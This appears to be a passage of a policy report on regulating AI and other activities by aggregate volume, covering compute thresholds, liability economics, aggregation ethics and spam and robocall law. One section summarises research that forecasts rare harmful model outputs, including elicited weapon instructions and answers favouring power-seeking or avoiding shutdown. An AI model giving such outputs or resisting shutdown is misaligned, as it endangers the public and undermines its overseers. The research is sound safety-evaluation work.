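# Regulating AI by aggregate volume of activity rather than individual acts

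## What it means to regulate by volume

Regulation by aggregate volume attaches legal duties, limits or penalties to a total instead of a single act, usually because some activities that do little harm individually do a great deal in bulk. The method is much older than modern AI. Under the US Clean Air Act, a new factory may need a permit if its yearly emissions pass a certain tonnage, and US banking law requires closer supervision of banks whose assets pass a certain sum. Since 2023, several governments have applied the method to AI, mostly by counting the calculations a developer performs to build a model.

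An ordinary rule against forging the sender's address on a commercial email applies to each message, so a single forgery breaks it. The U.S. Code's *Fraud and related activity in connection with electronic mail* (2011) instead regulates by volume. It covers forged headers, hijacked computers and falsely registered accounts, but only when someone sends "multiple" commercial messages, defined as more than 100 in 24 hours, with separate figures for longer periods. Under the daily threshold, a spammer who sends 100 messages with forged headers has not committed the offence, but the 101st completes it, even if it is identical to the first.

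A per-act rule judges each act by itself, however many similar acts there are. Whether an aggregate rule applies depends on a total summed over many acts, users or resources. The email offence mixes the two, because it requires deception or unauthorised access as well as a high volume. A company that sends a million honest newsletters does not commit it. Such mixtures are common enough that it is often more useful to ask which part of a statute depends on a total than to classify the whole statute.

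A rule can contain a number without regulating aggregate volume. A speed limit of 50 km/h, for example, applies to how fast someone is driving at each moment, and the police don't add one trip to another. A driver who does 60 for half an hour and then parks has broken the law, despite covering only 30 kilometres in that hour. Someone who always stays under the limit can drive 100,000 kilometres in a year legally.

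Economists of law distinguish between activity level and care level. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also uses driving as an example, where the activity level is how many miles someone drives and the care level is how cautiously they drive each mile. A speed limit regulates care, while a limit on the hours a lorry driver may drive in a day regulates activity and is a true aggregate rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) mentions an American limit on lead in children's products of 100 parts per million in any accessible part. Like the speed limit, this regulates care, because it applies to each product regardless of how many are made.

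### Training, inference and the FLOP

Most aggregate rules for AI count computation, so understanding them requires some knowledge of how developers build and run a model. A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, the first stage of training, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to particular uses. Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a question or a step in a longer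 task.

The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in a format resembling scientific notation. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026) explains that the dominant operation in deep learning is a multiplication joined to an addition, a × b + c. Engineers conventionally count this as two FLOP. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. In the current text of the European Union's AI Act, *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk) sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

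FLOP, the number of calculations in a training run, is easy to confuse with FLOPS (or FLOP/s), the speed of the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes them because regulators can set thresholds in either. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and which is no longer in force, used a speed threshold for one of its reporting duties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the threshold as 10²⁰ operations per second, for clusters of chips with fast enough networking. A cluster at exactly that speed would need 100,000 seconds, about 28 hours, to perform 10²⁵ operations, and longer in practice, since no cluster runs at full efficiency throughout. A cluster's speed is the sum of its chips' speeds, so a rule about it aggregates across resources but not across time.

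A single inference query takes little compute compared with training, needing at most a handful of chips for a few seconds. But *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* also notes that the total inference load can vastly exceed that of training, because one model may serve hundreds of millions of people.

OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list has a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. If a sender writes a 200-token instruction and gets back a 300-token email, the input costs $0.00004 and the output $0.00036, for a total of $0.0004. Ten thousand such emails, each worded for its own recipient, cost $4. When people had to write the emails, their wages limited the volume.

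That price has been falling. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. It also found that the cost of running the newest frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because those models are larger and do more reasoning before they answer. The falling price therefore applies to what earlier models could already do, which is probably enough for someone who wants to send bulk email or post fake reviews.

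### The six elements of an aggregate rule

Every aggregate rule counts some quantity, called its metric, such as operations, users, revenue, messages or tons of pollutant. The metric is often a proxy for a danger that nobody can measure directly. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes training compute as one of the "relevant approximations" for what a model can do. The choice of metric also determines what the rule leaves out. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing compute thresholds and finds that all of them count training and none attaches an obligation to inference, however large the total.

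The second element is the period over which activity is counted. The email offence has daily, 30-day and yearly windows, and each count includes only the emails sent within its window. The AI Act counts training compute cumulatively, with no window, so a developer who stops work for six months and then resumes does not start again from zero.

The aggregation rule determines whose acts, and which acts, count toward the total. It is less visible than the numerical threshold but can matter as much. Recital 111 adds together the computation used for activities meant to enhance a model before its release, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training examples produced by software). Excluding synthetic data would give the same model a smaller total. In the branch of the email offence that covers senders who register accounts under false identities, the U.S.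 Code counts messages from "any combination" of those accounts, so a spammer with five accounts does not get five separate allowances.

The fourth element is the number itself. The wording around it determines whether a rule covers a case exactly at the threshold. The email statute applies to *more than* 100 messages, while the EU's Digital Services Act gives special treatment to online platforms with *at least* 45 million monthly users in the Union. A number can also go out of date, and Article 51 directs the European Commission to amend the compute figure when technical developments make that necessary.

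Fifth is the consequence of crossing the line, which varies so much from rule to rule that it needs separate treatment below.

Finally, someone must count the activity. In a criminal trial over email, the prosecutor must prove the number of messages after the fact. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but it learns the number of users only after release. Bommasani and colleagues point out that it is hard to impose a duty on work that was finished before the total was known. They also warn against leaving the count wholly to the regulated company, citing an earlier New York law on AI under which companies decided for themselves whether they were in scope and there was little compliance. The compute rules are open to the same problem because, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, none of them provides an independent technical way to check the training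 compute that a developer reports.

### Four consequences

The mildest common type of volume threshold is a trigger, above which the activity stays lawful but extra duties begin. The AI Act sets one for training compute. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which classes it as a model with systemic risk and brings further obligations, but the developer may still train and sell it.

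A cap is a total that nobody may exceed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, two of which include caps on chip production. The difference between a trigger and a cap matters a good deal when the metric is rough, because a cap set at the wrong level can stop useful work altogether, while a misplaced trigger would burden a harmless developer with some paperwork or let a dangerous one avoid it.

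A law can use total volume solely to increase the punishment for conduct that is already an offence. The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* raises the maximum prison term for basic email fraud from one year to three if the volume exceeded, for instance, 2,500 messages in any 24 hours.

A charge per unit needs no threshold, because the bill rises with the total from the first unit onward. OpenAI's token prices are a private example, and a tax on each ton of a pollutant would work the same way. A flat charge is a borderline case of regulating by volume, since it treats the millionth unit like the first and only the bill is aggregate. But charges can also rise in steps. On its rate card for business customers, OpenAI doubles the standard input rate for requests above 272,000 input tokens, with an exception for some uses of its coding tool.

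### Capability thresholds, class actions and discrimination statistics

Writers on AI policy often use "threshold" for both compute totals and test results. The California report's definition covers both, since it includes any rule that compares a quantity with a set value and places heavier scrutiny on whatever exceeds it. A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, for example its score on a test of finding weaknesses in software. That score stays the same whether ten people use the model or ten million, so a capability threshold does not regulate by aggregate volume. Article 51 combines the two by making capability the legal criterion and compute only a basis for presuming it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) concedes that testing for capability would be more direct than using compute as a proxy, but notes that developers often discover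 what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it.

Regulating by volume differs from a class action, in which many people with similar complaints sue together, typically because each claim is too small to justify a lawsuit alone. A class action combines claims after the alleged harm, and the size of the class ordinarily does not make lawful conduct unlawful. An aggregate rule adds up the defendant's own activity and can apply before anyone has suffered a loss.

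Discrimination cases also rely on numbers, but on proportions rather than totals. An employer's screening software might pass 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants. If ten times as many people apply and the software passes 500 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, the disparity is the same size, though chance is a much less plausible explanation for it. A rule that imposed duties on any employer screening more than 1,000 applicants a year would cover only the second case, and it would apply even if the software passed men and women at equal rates.

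## When the total matters more than each act

The case for regulating a total has four premises:

1. Some harms depend on the total amount of an activity.
2. Rules that judge each act by itself do not control that total.
3. Officials can measure some quantity that tracks the harm.
4. They can attribute the total to someone.

If all four premises hold, a government has a good reason to attach duties or limits to the total. If premise 3 fails, the rule measures the wrong thing, and if premise 4 fails, there is nobody to apply it to. Whether those two hold depends on the facts of each field, such as how well training compute predicts danger and how easily a company can divide its activity among subsidiaries. The rest of the report tests them. Premises 1 and 2 are more general, and arithmetic and moral philosophy partly settle them.

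### More of the same harm, or a new one

In *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law* (2026), the American law professors McKenna and Hartzog distinguish two ways harm can depend on a total. When "scale is more", the same kind of harm grows with the amount of activity, though not necessarily in proportion. When "scale is different", a new kind of effect appears above some amount. One of their examples of the second is a benefit, herd immunity. Once enough people have had a vaccine, the disease stops spreading, even though no vaccine works for everyone. They say that 80% of the necessary vaccinations does not produce 80% of the immunity. This slightly overstates how abrupt the change is, since partial vaccination also slows a disease.

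They describe four ways in which scale can change a problem. It can change who is affected, as when a company with enough people's data can make predictions about people whose data it never collected. It can create problems that small numbers do not cause. A few delivery robots on a pavement are a nuisance, but a great many make it hard to walk there. Scale can also overturn assumptions about how much harm or effort an activity involves. Noting down information from a public web page seems harmless, but scraping software does this to millions of pages and builds profiles that nobody would have had time to compile by hand. Finally, scale can change which remedies work. One person can sue over one deception, but private lawsuits look futile against automated misinformation.

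The last of these is really evidence for premise 2, since it concerns the law's response and not the harm itself.

McKenna and Hartzog also discuss research on hiring software, which shows how easily a count can miss the new harm. Suppose 20 employers each reject half their applicants for arbitrary reasons. If the employers' reasons are unrelated, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all 20 is about one in a million. If all 20 buy the same screening software, the chance is one in two. The average applicant gets ten rejections either way, so an official who counted rejections would see no change and would do better to measure the software's market share.

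Crootof (2026), reviewing the article for Jotwell in *Different Kinds of Differences in Kind*, doubts that the line between "more" and "different" is so clear. Social media companies have to check a growing number of posts, which sounds like more of the same, but at some point the volume makes human checking impossible, which sounds like a new problem. Crootof observes that people who want new regulation tend to call a change one of kind, while people who don't tend to call it one of degree. This is a fair warning about rhetoric, but premise 1 still holds because harm depends on the total under either description. The distinction matters more later, in the choice between a charge on every unit and a threshold.

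More activity can also mean less harm per unit. Electric cars endangered pedestrians partly because people had learned to listen for engines. McKenna and Hartzog point out that if most cars are silent, pedestrians will probably stop relying on sound. The thousandth silent car on a town's roads could therefore be less dangerous than the tenth, even though a rule based on volume might treat it as worse.

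### The harmless torturers

Philosophers have a more basic objection to premise 1. If no single act makes a noticeable difference, it is unclear how anyone has done harm, or why a large number of such acts should be wrong.

The best-known version comes from Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). An essay in The New York Times describes its two scenarios. In one, each of a thousand torturers has a single victim and turns a dial a thousand times, raising the current until the victim is in agony. In the other, each torturer turns the dial once for every one of the thousand victims. The victims end up in the same agony, but no torturer has made any one of them noticeably worse off. Parfit thought the torturers acted just as wrongly in both scenarios. The writer Julian Sanchez summarises the point as asking whether an act belongs to a pattern that causes harm, as well as what it does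 in isolation.

Others have tried to show that the single turn matters even in isolation. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that a series of tiny contributions must cross a threshold somewhere, so each contribution has some chance of triggering a harm. Suppose the victim's pain gets worse at only 20 of the 1,000 settings, by a twentieth of the full agony each time. Someone who makes one turn without knowing which settings those are has a 2% chance of causing a twentieth of the agony. The expected harm is one thousandth of the agony, which is exactly a proportional share. Shrader-Frechette (1987) had already argued that probabilistic risk assessment handles supposedly imperceptible harms better than Parfit's own account does.

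Nefsky disputed Kagan's argument in a 2011 reply. One worry is that such arguments rely too much on people's reports of their own experience. Another is that they depend on a disputed view of vagueness, the problem of when a growing pile of sand becomes a heap.

In *Against the no-difference argument*, Elga (2023) offers a proof meant to avoid both worries. A thousand people each decide whether to raise a hand, and a machine then gives one victim a shock whose level equals the number of raised hands. Suppose that no level is worse than the one just below it. Lottery A picks a level from 0 to 999 at random, and lottery B picks one from 1 to 1,000. Raising every outcome of A by one level produces B, so if every step is harmless, it should be permissible to give the victim B instead of A. But B differs from A only in replacing a one-in-a-thousand chance of no shock with the same chance of the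 worst shock, so B is plainly worse for the victim. The excuse "my hand made no difference" assumes both that every step is harmless and that people may do whatever is certain to leave the victim no worse off, and these assumptions cannot both be true.

Elga doesn't answer a different excuse, that each person's chance of making a difference is too small to count. Premise 1 doesn't depend on whether this excuse works, because it is only the claim that the total matters, and everyone in this dispute agrees that a thousand turns of the dial cause agony. When one company produces the whole total, its responsibility is also fairly clear, as with the torturer who has a single victim. Responsibility is less clear when thousands of separate people contribute, which is a problem for premise 4.

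Parfit also had an argument about repeated decisions, quoted in the blog post *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012), that applies to officials who approve things one at a time. Suppose we think it better to give one person an extra year of life than to give any number of other people an extra minute. Among a million people, we could make that choice a million times, favouring a different person each time. Everyone would gain one year but forgo 999,999 minutes, or about 1.9 years, so decisions that each seemed right would together leave everyone worse off.

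### Careful drivers who drive too much

Premise 2 draws most on the economics of accident law. Under the negligence rule, which dominates in Britain, America and western Europe, people who cause an accident pay for it only if they took less than reasonable care. Under strict liability, they pay however careful they were. Shavell (1980) showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that the negligence rule can lead people to take proper care but still do too much of a risky activity. They don't pay for accidents they cause despite taking care, so they have no reason to consider those accidents when deciding how much of the activity to do.

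Suppose a driver is choosing how many trips to make in a week. Driving carefully costs the driver $1 a trip in lost time and lowers the expected loss to pedestrians from $9 a trip to $5. After subtracting that $1, the five possible trips are worth $12, $9, $6, $3 and $1 to the driver. Under a negligence rule, a careful driver owes nothing, so the driver takes care and makes all five trips. Under strict liability, the driver expects to pay $5 for each trip and makes only the three worth more than $5.

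| Rule | Trips | Worth to driver, after care | Loss to pedestrians | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 5 | $31 | $25 | $6 |
| Negligence with a stricter standard of care | 4 | $24 | $16 | $8 |
| Strict liability | 3 | $27 | $15 | $12 |

The driver is just as careful on the fourth and fifth trips as on the others, but those two trips harm pedestrians more than they benefit the driver. In Shavell's notation, x is the level of care, y the number of trips, a(x, y) their worth to the driver and l(x) the expected loss per trip. The net gain to society is a(x, y) − y·l(x). Under a negligence rule, a careful driver maximises a(x, y) and ignores the expected losses, which grow with y.

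The middle row of the table shows a partial remedy, also derived by Shavell. A court can demand more care than would otherwise be worthwhile to make the activity less attractive. Here it requires a further precaution that costs the driver $1.50 a trip and saves pedestrians only $1. The precaution is wasteful by itself, but it deters the driver from taking the fifth trip, and the net gain rises from $6 to $8. Tightening a per-act rule can therefore reduce the total, though inefficiently.

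Courts could ask whether the driver made too many trips. According to Shavell, they usually don't because a judge would have to decide how many miles a particular person ought to drive, which takes far more information than deciding whether someone drove carefully. A regulator who wants to cap trips has the same difficulty, because working out that the right cap is three requires knowing what each trip is worth to the driver. To set a charge of $5 a trip, the regulator needs to know only the harm each trip causes.

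Negligence is partly sensitive to volume. McKenna and Hartzog note that courts weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent, and that this harm grows with use. Suppose a safety filter would cost an AI company $1 million to build and would prevent an average of one cent of harm per output. At 10 million outputs it would prevent $100,000 of harm, so a court could reasonably excuse the company for not building it. At a billion outputs it would prevent $10 million, and leaving it out would look negligent. But once the company has built the filter, negligence gives it no reason to produce fewer outputs, even if the remaining harm from some of them exceeds their value.

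Strict liability is a more serious problem for premise 2. A court applying it looks at one accident at a time and doesn't need to know how many trips the driver made, yet the driver ends up making the right number. So premise 2 is false if it covers every per-act rule. It holds for rules about care, but it holds for strict liability only where something stops the injurer from paying the full cost.

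Several things often keep liability from limiting large-scale activities. Someone who loses five cents' worth of time to a junk call won't sue, and may not know who made the call. Shavell's model also leaves out the cost of running the legal system. Courts limit strict liability in ways that matter most for large-scale activities, generally reserving it for those that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018) considers this an error in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. McKenna and Hartzog mention another limit, the economic loss doctrine, under which courts refuse damages for purely financial harm that doesn't follow from injury or property damage. The usual justification is that liability would otherwise extend to an unmanageable number of people.

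Shavell proves that when pedestrians can also choose how much to walk, no liability rule based only on care and losses gets both sides to behave efficiently, because the driver and the pedestrian would each have to bear the whole loss. Negligence combined with a tax on driving can achieve this. The driver pays the state $5 a trip, and pedestrians, who receive no compensation, have a reason to limit how much they walk.

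A per-act rule such as negligence may be enough if the victims are the company's own customers. Diners who know the risk of food poisoning take it into account and eat out less. Similarly, a per-act rule should work tolerably well for an AI service that sometimes gives its subscribers bad advice, if they know how often it does so. It works much worse for people who never chose to deal with the service, such as the recipients of its spam.

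Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, apply a version of premise 2 to AI. They call rules for individual applications "brittle and porous", because a general model has too many uses for legislators to foresee and people can adapt it in ways its developer never intended. They want oversight to begin during development. This is a good argument for regulating models as well as their uses, but it doesn't by itself support counting anything, since a government could inspect every new model, however small. It needs a threshold only if inspecting them all would cost too much, and then premise 3 has to supply a quantity that picks out the right models to inspect.

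### Three harm curves

Whether a threshold makes sense depends on how harm rises with volume. In Shavell's model, doubling the activity doubles the expected loss, but many real activities don't behave like that. The table compares three invented cases. In the first column of results, every junk call wastes five cents of somebody's time. The second column shows the queue after 250 working days at an office that can review 500 filings a day. In the third, a dangerous recipe leaks, and the first copy does $1 million of harm while each later copy adds $1.

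| Number of calls, daily filings or copies | Junk calls: harm | Review office: filings waiting | Leaked recipe: harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.05 | 0 | $1,000,000 |
| 500 | $25 | 0 | $1,000,499 |
| 600 | $30 | 25,000 | $1,000,599 |
| 1,000 | $50 | 125,000 | $1,000,999 |

The harm from the junk calls grows in proportion to their number, so a threshold suits it badly. If duties began at 10,000 calls, a company could make 9,999 and do almost $500 of harm without having any duties, but one more call, no worse than the others, would trigger all of them. A charge of five cents a call would work better, because callers would make only the calls worth more than five cents to them. Strict liability would have the same effect if people actually sued.

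Administrative cost is the main reason to have a threshold anyway. If each call does five cents of harm and billing each caller costs the government $200 a year, billing someone who makes 1,000 calls cannot be worthwhile, because those calls do only $50 of harm. Exempting everyone below 4,000 calls would be reasonable. That threshold would be based on the cost of collection and would not indicate where calls become dangerous.

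At the review office, by contrast, an extra filing delays nobody until the total exceeds 500 a day. At 600 a day, the queue grows by 100 every day, and after 250 working days a new filing waits 50 working days to be read. A flat fee is hard to set because it discourages useful filings on quiet days and may be too low on busy ones. A limit of 500 a day, or a fee charged only when there is a queue, fits the problem much better.

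But the limit has to apply to the office's total. Two companies that file 300 documents each are both well under 500, but together they cause the backlog. It makes no sense to ask which filing was the 501st, since removing any one of them would have helped equally. The number of filings that causes a backlog can also change. If the office hires more readers, or uses software to do some of the reading, it might manage 1,000 a day, and a limit of 500 would then hold back filings for no reason. Real offices and online services have had this kind of overload, and the section on output limits covers their responses.

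Counting copies of the leaked recipe is useless because the first copy does more than 99.9% of the harm shown in any row. A threshold of 500 copies, or even two, would take effect after nearly all the damage was done. A per-act rule against disclosing the recipe at all would help, as would checks before a model's release. The same reasoning applies to AI, since a model that gives one capable person usable instructions for a weapon may do about as much harm as one that gives them to a thousand people.

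### Rare failures at a billion outputs a day

When only the first leak of the recipe matters, counting copies is not useful, but counting attempts to obtain it may be, because the number of attempts affects the chance of a leak.

If each output of a model independently has probability p of containing something dangerous, the chance that all N outputs are safe is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one dangerous output is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in ten million, a test of 1,000 outputs has about a 0.01% chance of producing a dangerous one, so the developer will almost certainly see nothing wrong. At a billion outputs a day, the same model would produce an average of 100 dangerous outputs a day, and the chance of a day without any is less than one in 10⁴³. At that rate, the chance of at least one dangerous output passes 50% after about 6.9 million outputs, which takes roughly ten minutes.

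A test that finds no failures is also weaker evidence than it seems. If 1,000 outputs contain no failure, the developer can be 95% confident only that p is below about 0.3%. At a billion outputs a day, that could still mean up to about three million failures a day. If p is one in ten million, the developer would need to test about 30 million outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure.

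In practice p varies enormously between requests. A question about cooking might have almost no chance of producing instructions for a weapon, while a carefully worded attempt to get round the safeguards might succeed one time in five. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) account for this variation by giving each query its own "elicitation probability", the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 minus the product of (1 − pᵢ) over all the queries. For three queries with probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 20%, that is 1 − 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.8, or about 21%. Nearly all of the risk comes from the worst query, so their forecasting method concentrates on predicting the highest elicitation probabilities.

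The researchers measure the elicitation probability, p, of every query in a small test and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it. To forecast the worst of 100,000 queries from a test of 1,000, they read off the score that only one query in 100,000 should exceed.

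The researchers tested this method on Claude models, using queries that sought instructions for 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful answer or keyword, which takes much less computation than sampling many full answers and judging each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure, made from 1,000 test queries, were typically wrong by a factor of about 20. That error is large, but a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was typically wrong by a factor of about 300. The simpler method also underestimated the worst query's risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake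 because they make a developer overconfident.

The method also did well on a different kind of behaviour. The researchers gave a model thousands of system prompts, the standing instructions that set up an assistant for a particular job, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

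These results make it plausible that developers can estimate a risk that depends on the total before they reach that total, but it is less certain how far the estimates extend. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, whereas going from a 1,000-query test to a billion queries is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues also assumed that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. But attackers change their wording when an attempt fails, so the real worst query may be worse than the line predicts.

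The right limit on a model's failure rate depends on its volume of use, so a per-act standard that sets the same small limit for every model would not suit them all. To expect no more than one failure a year, a service with 1,000 outputs a day needs a failure rate of one in 365,000, and a service with a billion outputs a day needs one in 365 billion. The smaller service probably couldn't test whether it met the stricter rate. If both were held to one in 365,000, the larger service would be allowed about a million failures a year.

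## How spam and robocall law count messages and calls

Junk calls and texts show how small harms add up. *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls* (Megaw, 2026) reports that Americans received more than 29.6 billion scam calls and texts in 2025 and lost $2 billion to these scams. The average loss was about seven cents per call or text, but losses are very uneven because most people hang up and a few lose their savings.

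American law and the large email providers count messages and calls differently. Some rules treat a high volume as a sign of abuse, others make callers pay for each unlawful call, and one uses only a percentage. These rules are a good test of premise 3, that officials can measure some quantity that tracks the harm.

### Three windows for forged email

The email offence described earlier comes from the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003. The text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, lists the volume thresholds for all three periods, including the higher ones that raise the maximum prison term to three years.

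| Period | Messages needed for the offence | Messages that raise the maximum term |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | More than 100 | More than 2,500 |
| 30 days | More than 1,000 | More than 25,000 |
| 1 year | More than 10,000 | More than 250,000 |

A spammer has to exceed only one of the thresholds, and the monthly and yearly ones catch people who spread their emails out. Someone who sends exactly 100 forged emails every day stays within the daily threshold but exceeds the monthly one on the eleventh day. Someone who sends 33 a day stays within the monthly threshold but exceeds the yearly one after about ten months. Only someone who sends 27 a day or fewer, about a quarter of the daily threshold, can continue indefinitely without exceeding any of them.

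The statute also counts the accounts and domain names a spammer registers. Registering them under a false identity is part of the offence only if it involves at least five email or online accounts, or two domain names (a domain name is the "example.com" part of an address). With 20 false accounts or 10 false domains, the maximum term is again three years. These numbers are probably better evidence of intent than the message counts. A person might open one account under a false name for privacy, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason to open twenty and send advertisements from them.

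An offender can also receive the longer sentence for causing losses of $5,000 or more within a year. This is the statute's most direct measure of harm, but it matters only once the prosecutor has proved the number of messages, because every version of the offence includes sending "multiple" messages, as the U.S. Sentencing Commission points out. Someone who empties a victim's bank account with a single forged email has not committed this offence, though ordinary fraud law applies. The Commission sentences the offence under its guideline for theft and fraud because it involves either misusing someone else's computer or deceit. On that view, the conduct is wrong because it is dishonest, and the volume only determines which cases warrant prosecution under this statute.

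A prosecutor also has to find the spammer, but an email provider can count messages as they arrive and refuse to deliver them without finding the sender.

### The 5,000-a-day line

*New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) announced requirements for anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. From February 2024, these bulk senders had to prove where their mail came from, let people unsubscribe from marketing with one click, and keep complaints low. Yahoo introduced similar requirements. From 5 May 2025, Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* applies the same threshold to mail sent to Outlook.com, but its special requirements for high-volume senders cover only proof of origin.

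Three standards provide that proof. SPF is a public list of the servers that may send mail for a domain. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature that lets the receiving server check that the message came from the domain and that nobody altered it on the way. DMARC checks that the domain in the visible "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM, and lets the domain's owner tell other servers what to do with messages that fail. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require SPF or DKIM from every sender and all three from bulk senders.

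The count is also meaningful only with proof of origin. Without it, a spammer could send a million messages in a bank's name, and the bank would be classed as the bulk sender. Premise 4, that officials can attribute the total to someone, therefore depends on authentication here.

Google counts all mail from one primary domain together, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. A shop that sends 2,500 messages a day from its main address and 2,500 from a "promotions" subdomain is therefore a bulk sender. (The section on splitting, below, covers spreading mail over unrelated domains.) Google counts only mail to personal Gmail accounts, and Microsoft counts only mail to Outlook.com, so a company that sends 4,000 messages a day to each is below both thresholds, even though it sends 8,000 in all.

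The threshold is also somewhat vague. Kumaran put it at more than 5,000, while the FAQ includes anyone who sends "close to 5,000 messages or more". Mailgun, an email delivery company, relays advice from Yahoo's Marcel Becker that any organisation that regularly sends mass mailings should consider itself a bulk sender. This vagueness would be unfair in a criminal statute, because people need to know in advance what could send them to prison, but it helps an email provider because senders can't safely plan to stay just below 5,000.

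Bulk sender status is permanent, so a charity that passes 5,000 messages during one Christmas appeal keeps it even if it never again sends more than ten a day. Under the email offence, by contrast, old messages stop counting once they fall outside each time window. Permanent status would be harsh if the duties were burdensome, but many of them are settings that a sender configures once. It also means that a sender gains nothing by alternating busy and quiet days.

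### Complaint rates

Google tells senders to keep the share of their messages that users report as spam below 0.1% (5 complaints per 5,000 messages) and never to let it reach 0.3% (15 complaints). It calculates the rate daily. A rate above 0.1% makes a bulk sender's mail less likely to reach the inbox. Above 0.3%, a bulk sender also loses access to "mitigation", Google's help with delivery problems, until the rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven consecutive days. Failing authentication can have worse consequences. Google stepped up enforcement in November 2025 and now rejects some non-compliant mail outright.

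Google can learn very little from a small sender's complaint rate. Suppose each message has a one-in-a-thousand chance of drawing a complaint, independently of the others. A sender of 100 messages has about a 10% chance of getting at least one complaint, and a single complaint makes the rate 1%, more than three times Google's higher ceiling of 0.3%. A sender of 5,000 messages expects five complaints, and has less than a one-in-4,000 chance of getting the 15 or more that would reach that ceiling. This is a good reason to pair the rate with a volume threshold, even if big senders are no more dangerous than small ones.

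However, the 0.1% ceiling on complaints does not get stricter as a sender grows. A company sending five million messages a day could draw almost 5,000 complaints and still be under it. The rule limits the rate of complaints, so the total amount of unwelcome mail can still grow with volume.

### What the sender rules changed

Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's figures on the new requirements. Unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65%, with 265 billion fewer in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders followed best security practices. Valimail, which sells email authentication, also counted 2.5 million domains that newly adopted authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024.

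The rules clearly changed what senders do, but it is less clear that they reduced spam, because a fraudster can also buy a domain and authenticate it. Kumaran wrote that Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails every day. A fall of 265 billion messages over a year equals about 18 days of blocked email, even if all of those messages would have been unwanted.

The volume threshold may not be the main reason authentication increased, either. In 2022 Google introduced a per-act rule requiring some form of authentication from all senders, and Kumaran reports that unauthenticated mail then fell by 75%. The 5,000-message threshold let Google require more of large senders without adding to the burden on others. In Mailgun's survey, 37% of senders did not know about the 2024 requirements, but the company notes that many low-volume senders had little to change.

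### Five hundred dollars a call

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act has no volume threshold for robocalls. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v McKesson Corp* (2025) explains that the Act sets minimum damages of $500 for each unlawful fax. The same minimum applies to each unlawful robocall, so a caller who makes 100,000 of them could owe $50 million.

Letting recipients claim $500 per call answers an earlier objection to relying on liability, that nobody will sue over five cents' worth of lost time. The sum is far more than the harm from one call, but most people who receive a junk call never make a claim. If each call does five cents of harm and one recipient in 10,000 claims $500, the caller pays an average of five cents a call, which equals the harm. If one in 100 claims, the caller pays $5 a call, a hundred times too much. A fixed sum per call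 is therefore right for only one level of enforcement. A class action can bring in nearly everyone who received the same call, and a business that misunderstood the consent rules could then go bankrupt over calls that did little damage.

The worst callers often can't pay what they owe. The Federal Trade Commission's *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2008) lists penalties the agency had won under its telemarketing rule. Voice-Mail Broadcasting, which had abandoned more than 46 million calls, received a $3 million penalty. It had to pay only $180,000, or 0.4 cents a call, because it could not afford the rest. Star Satellite, with 80 million abandoned calls, had to pay $75,000 of a $4 million penalty, or about a tenth of a cent a call. These were government penalties, not TCPA damages, but a company with no money is equally hard to deter with either.

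### Three abandoned calls in a hundred

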